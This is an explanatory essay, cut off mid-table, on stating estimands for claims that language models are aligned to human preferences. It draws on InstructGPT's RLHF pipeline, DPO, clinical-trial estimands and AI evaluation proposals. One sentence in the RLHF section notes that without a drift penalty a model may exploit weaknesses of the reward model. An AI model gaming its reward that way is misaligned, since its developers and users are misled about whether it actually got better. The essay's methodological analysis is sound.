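# Stating the Estimand Before Claiming a Language Model Was Aligned to Human Preferences

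## How a language model is trained on human comparisons: InstructGPT

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns grammar, style and a good deal of knowledge. But a program that continues text well does not reliably do what its users want, so many developers add a later stage of training. In this stage, people compare the model's responses, and the training makes the kind of response they chose more likely. Developers often then describe the model as aligned to human preferences.

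That description is incomplete as a report of a result. To check the result, a reader would need to know which people gave the preferences, whom they represent, which requests, or prompts, they read, which responses they chose between, what instructions they followed, and what the developer did when two of them disagreed. The same model can look better or worse aligned depending on the answers, even if the calculations are correct.

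An estimand is the precisely defined quantity that a study aims to estimate. The estimator is the procedure applied to the study's data, and the estimate is the resulting number. *Introduction to Estimands* (2025), a guide for clinical researchers from Core Clinical Sciences, defines the terms in roughly this general way. The glossary of the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of an international guideline, defines the estimand more narrowly in terms of a treatment effect, whose description must specify the population, the treatments and the variable, among other things.

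Suppose a city wants to know what share of its adult residents would prefer response A to response B on a question about parking permits. That share is the estimand. Asking 500 randomly chosen residents and counting how many prefer A is the estimator, and the result, 62%, is the estimate. If the city had asked 500 of its own employees instead, the counting and the margin of error would have been the same, but the 62% would have estimated the share of city employees who prefer A.

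### The training pipeline

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a useful case because its developers described in some detail whose preferences they used. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used a procedure now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models are outdated, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still present the procedure as the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

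The researchers trained InstructGPT in three stages. In the first, paid contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples to imitate those answers. The resulting supervised model was the starting point for the other two stages.

In the second stage, labelers ranked four to nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses were samples from the supervised model. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a response *y* to a prompt *x*.

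To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero.

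Training then means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With *y<sub>w</sub>* for the response the labeler ranked higher and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the lower one, the loss to minimize is

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters. If the model gives the labeler's choice a lead of one point, that pair adds 0.31 to the average. If it puts the rejected response one point ahead, the pair adds 1.31. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step. When they shuffled the pairs into one large pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent.

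The formula has a score for each response but no term for the person judging, so it treats a persistent disagreement between two labelers the same as one labeler's inconsistency. It also does not account for ties, which the labeling interface encouraged when two responses seemed about equally good.

In the third stage the language model itself changes. It receives a prompt, produces a response, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The researchers used about 31,000 prompts here, all from customers, and no new human judgements. The quantity they maximized was

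$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\big[\log\pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

In this expression, π<sup>RL</sup> is the model in training, π<sup>SFT</sup> is the supervised model it started from, and each π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*. The term with β penalizes drift from the supervised model. It subtracts 2.3β from the reward for a response that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without getting any better in people's judgment. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because training on the reward alone had lowered scores on several public tests, including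 reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

The finished model is therefore a compromise. How far it moves towards what labelers liked depends on β, which the developers set.

To evaluate the trained models, the researchers again had labelers compare responses, this time to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Their main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to another's. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

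A win rate depends on which two models are compared and how they are used. GPT-3 does better when the prompt opens with a few worked examples, and two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 without such an opening and 71% against GPT-3 with the best one they found. Both figures are sound, but neither measures how aligned InstructGPT is.

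### Direct preference optimization

RLHF trains one model to score and another to respond. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the first. They began from the fact that the objective with the drift penalty, leaving aside the extra term for ordinary text, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

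The best model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. *Z*(*x*) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing but that subtraction. Let *q<sub>w</sub>* be the preferred response's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model, and let *q<sub>l</sub>* be the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss becomes

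$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{q_l}{q_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

and a developer can train the language model on it directly. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It simplifies the estimator a great deal. The questions about the estimand stay where they were, since the same choices by the same people go in at the start.

### Who compared, and what they read

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data work. To screen candidates, the researchers measured how often each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses. They also graded the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked for which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to recognize sensitive speech. They applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade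 of 6, and otherwise used their judgement.

Nineteen of the labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Labelers on the training team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The InstructGPT paper calls this quite high, and it is about the rate at which researchers had agreed among themselves in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. But an agreement rate does not show how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If 84% of labelers preferred one response and 16% the other on every comparison, two labelers picked at random would agree about 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if the team were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The team would have a clear majority preference on every comparison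 in the first case, but on fewer than half in the second. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the training data can rarely show which case is closer to what happened.

To test whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the labelers who trained it, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, which is close to how often one labeler's choice matches another's.

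This is good evidence that the preferences of the forty training labelers were not unusual. It covers only people recruited the same way, because the held-out labelers came from the same vendors. The held-out labelers had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the training labelers did, so screening probably did not produce the agreement.

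The prompts were a selected sample too. Most came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, where OpenAI warned them that it might train on what they typed. None came from customers who had built the models into their own products. Labelers wrote some of the prompts for the first two stages. Around 96% of the data was in English. Requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6% of the customer prompts for the reward model, and chat made up only 8.4%, which is very different from the mix one would expect from a chatbot's users.

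The researchers also capped each user at 200 prompts. This limits how much any one user counts, but a user with 200 prompts in the data still counts for far more than a user with one. The preferences being measured are therefore those for a typical prompt, which may differ from those of a typical user.

### What the authors claimed, and what they left open

In the section "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Paid labelers made the choices, while the researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the result by supplying the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees.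 The researchers acknowledge that these customers do not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect, and that no single system could match everybody's preferences at once.

The labelers' role can be interpreted in more than one way. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, his word for anyone who judges responses. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about something, such as a fact or a community's views. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public would. He places InstructGPT's labelers in the first role, citing their screening for agreement with the researchers and the researchers' remark that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

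Coyne's reading fits the screening well but the rest less neatly, because the InstructGPT paper names the labelers' preferences before the researchers' own. Coyne also notices features that count against it, such as asking candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognize. He doubts that a labeler told to check that a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Whom the labelers represent matters a good deal for the estimand. If the 40 people from two vendors stand in for the researchers, they are a measuring instrument and their nationality is a detail, but if they stand in for the public, they are a poor sample.

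The table sets out how much of an estimand the study fixed.

| Part of the estimand | What Ouyang and colleagues stated | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 contractors, with their vendors, the screening and a partial survey | Any wider population whose preferences the contractors' choices estimate |
| Prompts | Mainly Playground customers, mostly in English, with a cap per user | How the result carries over to other users and other uses |
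| Compared responses | Named models in the evaluation; mostly samples from the supervised model in training | Whether other samples would have led to other scores |
| Judgement | Written instructions covering helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness | One order of priority for training and evaluation; the judgement of the customer who wrote the prompt |
| Combining judgements | A win rate over all comparisons | What to do when labelers disagree |

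The gap in the row on judgement comes from a change in the labelers' instructions. While collecting training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The win rate therefore measured a different variable from the one the reward model learned. In one respect this makes the 85% more impressive, because the model won on a standard that its training had not put first. But the 85% does not measure how well training captured the preferences the model was fitted to.

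Neither set of instructions captured the preference of the person who wrote the prompt. Labelers inferred what that person wanted from the prompt alone, without seeing where the response would be used, and skipped prompts whose purpose was too unclear. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that a labeler's guess and the user's intention may differ, but its data do not measure how often they did.

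"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that it has no answer to disagreement among labelers. It says that matching the average labeler may be the wrong aim, and that for text that mainly affects a minority group, one might want to give members of that group more weight. Changing the weights would change the summary measure, and could favour a different model.

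### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

InstructGPT at least states whose preferences it used. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of the field does not. Its title borrows the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's name for a term with no fixed meaning, which different groups can rally around because each gives it a meaning of its own. In the literature the paper surveyed, researchers took alignment to mean agreement with people's wants, intentions, goals, values or preferences, and the preferences might be revealed, stated or idealized. Few readers would object to any of these in the abstract, but a dataset requires something more specific, because somebody has to write the question that annotators will answer. One evaluation the paper found still left the term abstract, asking raters how far an edit had improved a response's alignment with human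 values.

They propose that developers report which behaviour is in scope and who defines it. The behaviour can be broad, such as "the better response", or limited to named traits such as honesty. In a prescriptive project, annotators receive detailed definitions and departures from them count as errors, while in a descriptive project, annotators apply their own understanding and their differences may be what is being studied. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries was broad and prescriptive, since labelers chose the best summary using a detailed account of what makes one good. Anthropic, another AI developer, named helpfulness and harmlessness as its targets but let its workers interpret the words themselves.

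Kirk and colleagues do not argue that one approach is better. They grant that the choice matters little in extreme cases, since annotators hardly need a definition to give a low rating to a response that threatens someone's life. But they worry about less extreme cases, where the habits of a few companies and their contractors can be mistaken for universal values. They single out the InstructGPT paper for praise because it explicitly described the roles that researchers, labelers and OpenAI had played.

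The two decisions cover the behaviour and who has the authority to define it, so in statistical terms they mostly specify the variable. Stating an estimand requires more, because a developer could report both decisions without saying which prompts people saw or how their votes were combined. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this and mention weights and aggregation as further choices outside their scheme.

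### What developers disclosed in 2026

Companies still use human comparisons to build their models. Coyne describes RLHF as the dominant method, DPO as increasingly popular, and feedback from other AI models as a major new trend. He also finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for annotation choices.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model and its testing, has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' terms and policies, reproduces a clause from the card. The clause lists the work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. It also commits Anthropic to using data-work platforms that pay fairly and keep their workplaces safe. It gives no number of workers, countries, screening test or rate of agreement, and it does not describe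 the prompts. Anthropic's card for the later Claude Opus 5 has a section under the same heading. Its contents list shows that section and the next starting on the same page, so the account of crowd workers is less than a page long. The InstructGPT paper has several pages of appendix about its forty workers.

OpenAI's disclosures for GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, have a different emphasis. OpenAI prepared a summary of the training content under the European Union's AI Act. Its entry for text lists a total of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public data, data from partners, synthetic data and text written by humans. The entry describes the kinds of material used and was not designed to record which people preferred which responses.

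In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra "is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier model. OpenAI thus names the two things compared, which the word "aligned" alone would not do. As support, it cites a new suite of its own alignment evaluations and changes to training, from the choice of initial data to the grading of responses. In 2022, OpenAI's main evidence for alignment was how often forty contractors and their held-out colleagues preferred one response to another. A reader who assumed that "aligned" still had that meaning would mistake the 2026 claim for a finding about people's preferences, when the evidence offered is a set of tests that OpenAI chose.

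## How drug trials state their estimand, and two proposals for AI evaluation

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem, because "the effect" of a drug can mean several things. Suppose a trial compares a diabetes drug with a placebo for six months. Some placebo patients' blood sugar rises to an unsafe level, so their doctors prescribe a second drug. By the final visit the second drug has lowered it, and the placebo group looks healthier than it would have on placebo alone. If one analyst includes these patients' final measurements and another excludes them, they report different effects from the same trial, though neither has made an error.

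The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write common rules, addressed this in E9(R1), an addendum to its guideline on trial statistics. ICH adopted the addendum in November 2019, and the FDA treats it as a nonbinding recommendation. The original 1998 guideline had introduced the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers follow all patients to the end of the trial and analyse each one in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop taking the drug. ICH still treats random assignment as the cornerstone of a trial. But it now questions whether the intention-to-treat effect is always the one that doctors and regulators most need. It asks researchers to decide which effect they want to estimate before they design the trial, rather than choose a question to suit easily collected data or a familiar method of analysis.

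### Five attributes and five strategies

*Are estimands being correctly used?* (Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the five attributes that researchers must define: treatment, population, variable, summary measure and the handling of intercurrent events. *PIONEER 1* (Aroda, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of semaglutide tablets that defined each one clearly. The treatment was a daily tablet of 3, 7 or 14 mg, compared with an identical-looking placebo. The population was adults with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar stayed too high on diet and exercise alone. The variable was the change over 26 weeks in HbA1c, the percentage of a patient's haemoglobin that carries sugar, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The summary measure was the difference between the groups' average changes.

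An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment begins and either changes what the recorded outcome means or prevents anyone from recording it. For example, taking a second diabetes drug changes what a blood test shows about the first, and death prevents the test. ICH does not regard such events as flaws in a trial, since patients also stop taking drugs and switch to others in ordinary practice. But it wants researchers to define the events in enough detail to be useful. Stopping a drug because it makes the patient ill may need different handling from stopping because it does nothing.

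ICH describes five strategies for handling these events. Researchers can use different strategies for different events in the same trial.

| Strategy | Outcome that counts | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The actual outcome, whether or not the event happened | Researchers use the final blood test of every diabetes patient, including those who took a second drug. |
| Hypothetical | The outcome the patient would have had in a stated scenario without the event | Researchers estimate what the final blood test would have shown if no second drug had been available. |
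| Composite | An outcome redefined to include the event | In a trial of a drug for nasal polyps, a patient who needs surgery counts as having done badly. |
| While on treatment | The outcome up to the event | Researchers judge a drug for the symptoms of a terminal illness by the patient's symptoms before death. |
| Principal stratum | The outcome among only those patients who would, or would not, have the event | Researchers ask how a vaccine changes the severity of infection among people who would become infected even after vaccination. |

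Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2023) discuss the nasal-polyp trial in *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials*. Surgery is a bad outcome for a patient who hoped the drug would make it unnecessary, but it improves the nasal scores that the trial records. Under a treatment-policy strategy, a patient whose drug failed could therefore end with an excellent score because of the surgery.

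The hypothetical strategy needs more explanation than the others because researchers have to specify the scenario. ICH cites "if the patient does not take additional medication" as an example of confusing wording. The phrase could describe a patient who has no access to the medication or one who is well enough not to need it, and these two patients would have quite different blood sugar levels.

Researchers can easily confuse intercurrent events with missing data. A patient who stops taking her tablets but attends the final visit has had an intercurrent event, but no data are missing. If a patient takes every tablet and then moves abroad before the final visit, data are missing without any intercurrent event. Whether a measurement counts as missing can also depend on the estimand. If a laboratory loses the final blood test of a patient who took a second drug, the result is missing under a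 treatment-policy estimand but not under a hypothetical one, because researchers would have set that test aside anyway and predicted the result without the second drug. ICH does not count measurements after a patient's death as missing, because they do not exist.

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers keep the estimand and vary the assumptions behind the estimate. They might first assume that patients who dropped out fared as well as similar patients who stayed, then calculate how much worse the dropouts would have to have fared for the drug's advantage to vanish. If the difference would have to be implausibly large, the original result is more believable. But switching from a treatment-policy to a hypothetical strategy changes the question, so a different result doesn't mean the first one was fragile. For the same reason, ICH warns that changing the estimand partway through a trial can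 damage the trial's credibility.

### Two effects from the same patients

Aroda and colleagues stated two estimands for their trial. They enrolled 703 patients at 93 sites in nine countries and divided them equally among the three doses and placebo. The patients' average HbA1c at the start was 8.0%. Doctors could prescribe a rescue drug if a patient's fasting blood sugar stayed above 240 mg per decilitre in weeks 8 to 13, or above 200 from week 14.

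Their treatment-policy estimand was the effect in all these patients, whatever else they took and whether or not they kept taking the tablets. Their "trial product" estimand was the effect in the same patients if they had all stayed on their assigned tablets for the full 26 weeks without taking a rescue drug. The table shows the drug's advantage over placebo in percentage points of HbA1c, with 95% intervals, and the share of patients in each group who took another drug to lower their blood sugar, either as rescue or after stopping the tablets.

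| Group | Treatment-policy estimand | Trial product estimand | Took another glucose-lowering drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) | 9.1% |
| 7 mg | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.1) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | 4.6% |
| 14 mg | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.3) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | 4.0% |
| Placebo | | | 19.7% |

The abstract of *PIONEER 1* reports that semaglutide at the highest dose, 14 mg, lowered HbA1c by 1.1 points more than placebo under the treatment-policy estimand and by 1.4 points more under the trial product estimand. Most of the difference between these results probably comes from the placebo group, where almost one patient in five took another drug. This is easier to see in fasting blood sugar, which fell by 3.2 mg per decilitre in the placebo group under the treatment-policy estimand but rose by 4.0 under the trial product estimand. In the 14 mg group, it fell by 32.9 and 36.7 respectively.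 The drug's advantage over placebo was therefore about 11 mg per decilitre larger under the trial product estimand, and roughly two thirds of that increase came from the placebo group.

The choice of estimand also affected the conclusion about weight. Under the treatment-policy estimand, patients on 7 mg lost 0.9 kg more than placebo patients, with an interval from a loss of 1.9 kg to a gain of 0.1 kg, so the trial did not establish an effect. Under the trial product estimand, they lost 1.0 kg more, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8 kg, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. A reader who looked only for significance would draw different conclusions from two estimates that are only 0.1 kg apart.

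Aroda and colleagues also used a different estimator for each estimand. For the treatment policy, they used every final measurement they had and filled in the missing ones from patients with a similar treatment history. For the trial product, they used only measurements from before a patient stopped the tablets or took a rescue drug, and relied on a statistical model for the rest. Some of the difference between the estimates may come from these methods. The placebo group's greater improvement under the treatment policy is what one would expect from the estimands, though, and Aroda and colleagues attribute it to rescue drugs.

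Keene and colleagues argued in 2023 that a drug has no single true effect until someone specifies how to handle events such as rescue medication. A health service that wants to know how its patients will fare if doctors start prescribing semaglutide has good reason to use the 1.1 estimate. A patient who wants to know what the tablets will do if she keeps taking them has more use for 1.4, although that estimate also counts people who could not tolerate the tablets as if they had stayed on them.

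Companies choose which figure to put first. In a 2025 trial of Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron, patients on the highest dose lost 12.4% of their body weight according to the company's release, as ConsultantLive's *ATTAIN-1* reported. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave 11.2%, according to BioSpace's *Lilly paints competitive profile for obesity pill with detailed late stage data*. The higher figure is an estimate of the weight loss if all participants had stayed on the pill and taken none of certain other weight-loss treatments. Lilly labelled it an "efficacy estimand", so a careful reader could tell what it meant.

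### How well researchers follow the guideline

Clark and colleagues searched 29,212 applications submitted between January 2011 and December 2020 to the UK's Health Research Authority, which oversees ethical review. Only 122 contained the word "estimand", and 81 of those tried to define at least one attribute of their main estimand. The term appeared in about 3 protocols per year before ICH published its draft and in 23 in the year after it adopted the final version, which was still only 2% of that year's applications.

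Many of the 81 protocols had gaps or mistakes. The variable was correct in 73% of them, the summary measure in 54%, the treatment in 44% and the population in 36%. The most common mistake with the population, in 43% of protocols, was to describe the patients who would be analysed instead of the patients the question was about. Under the excerpted definition in *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials*, the population of interest may be every participant even if the analysis leaves some out. Six protocols listed missing data as an intercurrent event. The share of protocols with correct definitions barely changed after the guideline came out.

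These results go no later than the first year of the final guideline, and practice may have improved since. The search could also miss a protocol that described its effect precisely without using the word "estimand". But all 81 protocols were for drug trials, and at least 76 had industry sponsors, who have specialist statisticians and must satisfy a regulator. If their protocols often left out an attribute, we should not expect AI developers to supply all five without being asked. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* adds that many clinicians still do not know the concept well.

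Troxel and colleagues raised a more basic objection, about the choice of strategies, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2026. They recommended that journals put only treatment-policy results in the body of an article and move the others to a supplement. They argued that a hypothetical effect is often of limited value because the scenario never happened, and that estimating it takes assumptions that the data generally cannot test. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) replied in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, with PIONEER 1 as their example. They pointed out that treatment-policy estimates also need untestable assumptions once patients drop out, because researchers must then guess both how those patients fared and what other treatments they received. A trial's main estimand can also be hypothetical by agreement with a European regulator, and a journal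 following the recommendation would then move the trial's main result to the supplement.

Three of the five people who wrote the reply work for drug companies, including Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide and paid for PIONEER 1, but their point about assumptions is still good. The objection is stronger against particular scenarios. ICH doubts the value of asking how patients would have fared if they had kept taking a drug that was making them ill, and the trial product estimand in PIONEER 1 includes such patients. In the 14 mg group, 7.4% stopped because of side effects, mostly in the gut. Clark and colleagues also found that researchers seldom describe their scenarios. Of 15 protocols with a hypothetical strategy for patients who stopped treatment, 11 did not explain what would have led those patients to continue, and none of the five with a hypothetical strategy for rescue drugs explained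 its scenario. Publishing both effects seems better than hiding one, provided that the researchers describe the scenario they imagined.

### Binette and Reiter: state what was actually estimated

AI researchers usually evaluate a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and report the share it gets right. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the ICH framework to this practice. They ask evaluators first to name the purpose of the evaluation and the models under test, and then to define an estimand with four components:

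- the scope, meaning the population of tasks or cases that the result is supposed to cover;
- the acquisition and handling of data, including what happens when annotators disagree or leave a label out;
- the metric, which is what the evaluator measures for each case;
- the aggregation, which is how the evaluator combines the measurements.

They want these entries placed prominently in a report, not in its footnotes. They consider an evaluation to have gone wrong when it produces a rank reversal, in which the evaluator picks the worse of two models.

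One of their examples uses Format-Following, a benchmark of 494 items that test whether a model can lay out its answer as instructed. They divided the items into easy, hard and expert, according to how well a group of language models did on them, and compared two small models. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy items and 36% of hard ones, and Mistral 7B on 80% and 45%. They ignored the expert items, which such small models almost always failed.

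Which model is better at following formats then depends on how many hard items the test contains. If *h* is the share of hard items and the rest are easy, the average success rates in per cent are

$$\text{Llama}=88-52h,\qquad \text{Mistral}=80-35h$$

and they are equal when *h* = 8/17, or about 47%. With 40% hard items Llama wins by 67.2 to 66.0, and with 60% hard items Mistral wins by 59.0 to 56.8. Nothing about either model has changed. Someone who assembled the benchmark without deciding on the share of hard items has chosen the winner by accident.

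The arithmetic would apply to any two models whose scores cross in this way, but it is less certain that these two models' scores do. Each category has about 165 items, so gaps of 8 and 9 points are roughly two standard errors or a little less, assuming the two models' scores are independent. A second set of items might not show the same crossing.

The unit an evaluator counts can matter as much as the mix. Binette and Reiter took 400 photographs of 40 people and compared two programs that sort photographs by person. They scored the programs on pairs of photographs, with a measure that rewards finding true matches and penalizes false ones. On all the pairs, one program scored 0.87 and the other 0.73. But when they repeatedly drew 10 people at random and scored both programs on only those people's photographs, the worse program scored higher 66% of the time. Sampling people at random did not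 give a random sample of pairs, because about 2% of all the pairs showed the same person twice, compared with 9% of the pairs in a sample of ten people. The sample therefore offered far fewer chances of a false match. A developer who samples users and then reports a result about prompts, or the reverse, could make a similar mistake.

Binette and Reiter also propose that when an evaluator wants to estimate one quantity but the data collection leads to another, the evaluator should state the second quantity as the estimand. They apply this to an earlier evaluation, by Binette and colleagues, of a system for working out which patents belong to the same inventor. To save effort, the annotators corrected the system's own groupings instead of starting from scratch, and annotators who work this way tend to leave doubtful groupings alone. The score therefore measured how far the system's output differed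 from a version with only the sufficiently obvious errors removed. Binette and Reiter write that the evaluation should have stated this directly instead of listing a possible bias among its caveats, and that the quantity was still useful for improving the system.

Under this rule, InstructGPT's 85% win rate estimates the preferences of a few dozen contractors from two vendors, working under one set of instructions. A developer who describes it as an estimate of human preferences has stated the wrong estimand, even if they note that the sample was limited.

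The rule is in tension with the ICH guideline, under which researchers should start from the question and not let the data determine it. Clark and colleagues counted it as an error when a protocol defined its population by the patients who ended up in the analysis. A developer who followed only Binette and Reiter's rule could honestly declare the cheapest annotators to be the population and still learn nothing of interest. A developer can satisfy both the rule and the guideline by stating the intended quantity before collecting the data and the quantity actually estimated afterwards, so that readers can judge how much they differ.

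### NIST: this benchmark, or questions like these

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the narrower question of what a benchmark score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two possible estimands. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

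The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. Take a model that always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 140 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no margin of error, because running the test again would give the same result. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger population, the estimate of generalized accuracy is also 70%, but with a margin of

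$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}}\approx 0.064$$

or about 6 points either way, since another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. For a model whose answers vary from one run to the next, both estimates have some uncertainty. Repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy almost to nothing, but they cannot remove the part of the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from the choice of questions.

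Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 language models on three widely used benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator can then correctly report that one model beat another on the test and still lack good evidence that it would do so on similar questions. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

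They also recommend a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each language model is. It requires more assumptions but gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It can also separate variation in results on the same question from variation between questions, which an average does not show. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results on any one question were more consistent, but the differences between questions were larger. A user who could learn which table questions to avoid would therefore be better off than one who faced the less predictable errors on the arguments.

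Generalized accuracy still depends on what "similar" means. The formula above assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a population, but people usually write benchmark questions or pick them for a purpose. A wider interval accounts for random variation in which questions are drawn, but it does not correct for differences between those questions and the ones users ask. For that, an evaluator needs to state the scope that Binette and Reiter ask for, such as the distribution of prompts by format and difficulty.

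### From drug trials to preferences

Both proposals mainly concern tasks on which a model can succeed or fail. Binette and Reiter's framework treats annotators as part of data handling, where they are a possible source of error and inconsistency. That works for tasks such as identifying the inventor of a patent. When two people disagree about which of two responses is better, both may be reporting their preferences accurately, so a claim about preferences has to include people in its population.

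The population of a preference claim also has to consist of comparisons, not just people. Each record in a preference study comes from one person, one prompt and two responses, and a developer could change the result by changing any of them.

*Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* extends the ICH attributes beyond drugs to psychological treatments delivered over the internet. It warns researchers not to equate the treatment with the program. The program is the main part of a regimen that also specifies, for instance, whether patients may take antidepressants and what happens in an emergency. Similarly, a language model is the main part of a product that also includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, any tools it can use, and limits on response length.

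Each patient in PIONEER 1 took either semaglutide or placebo, so the researchers had to infer the effect by comparing groups. An annotator usually reads both responses and chooses between them, which removes the need for a separate control group. The variable is therefore a judgement about two texts side by side, while most users see one response and then act on it or ignore it.

| Attribute | Entry in PIONEER 1 | Entry in a claim about preferences |
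|---|---|---|
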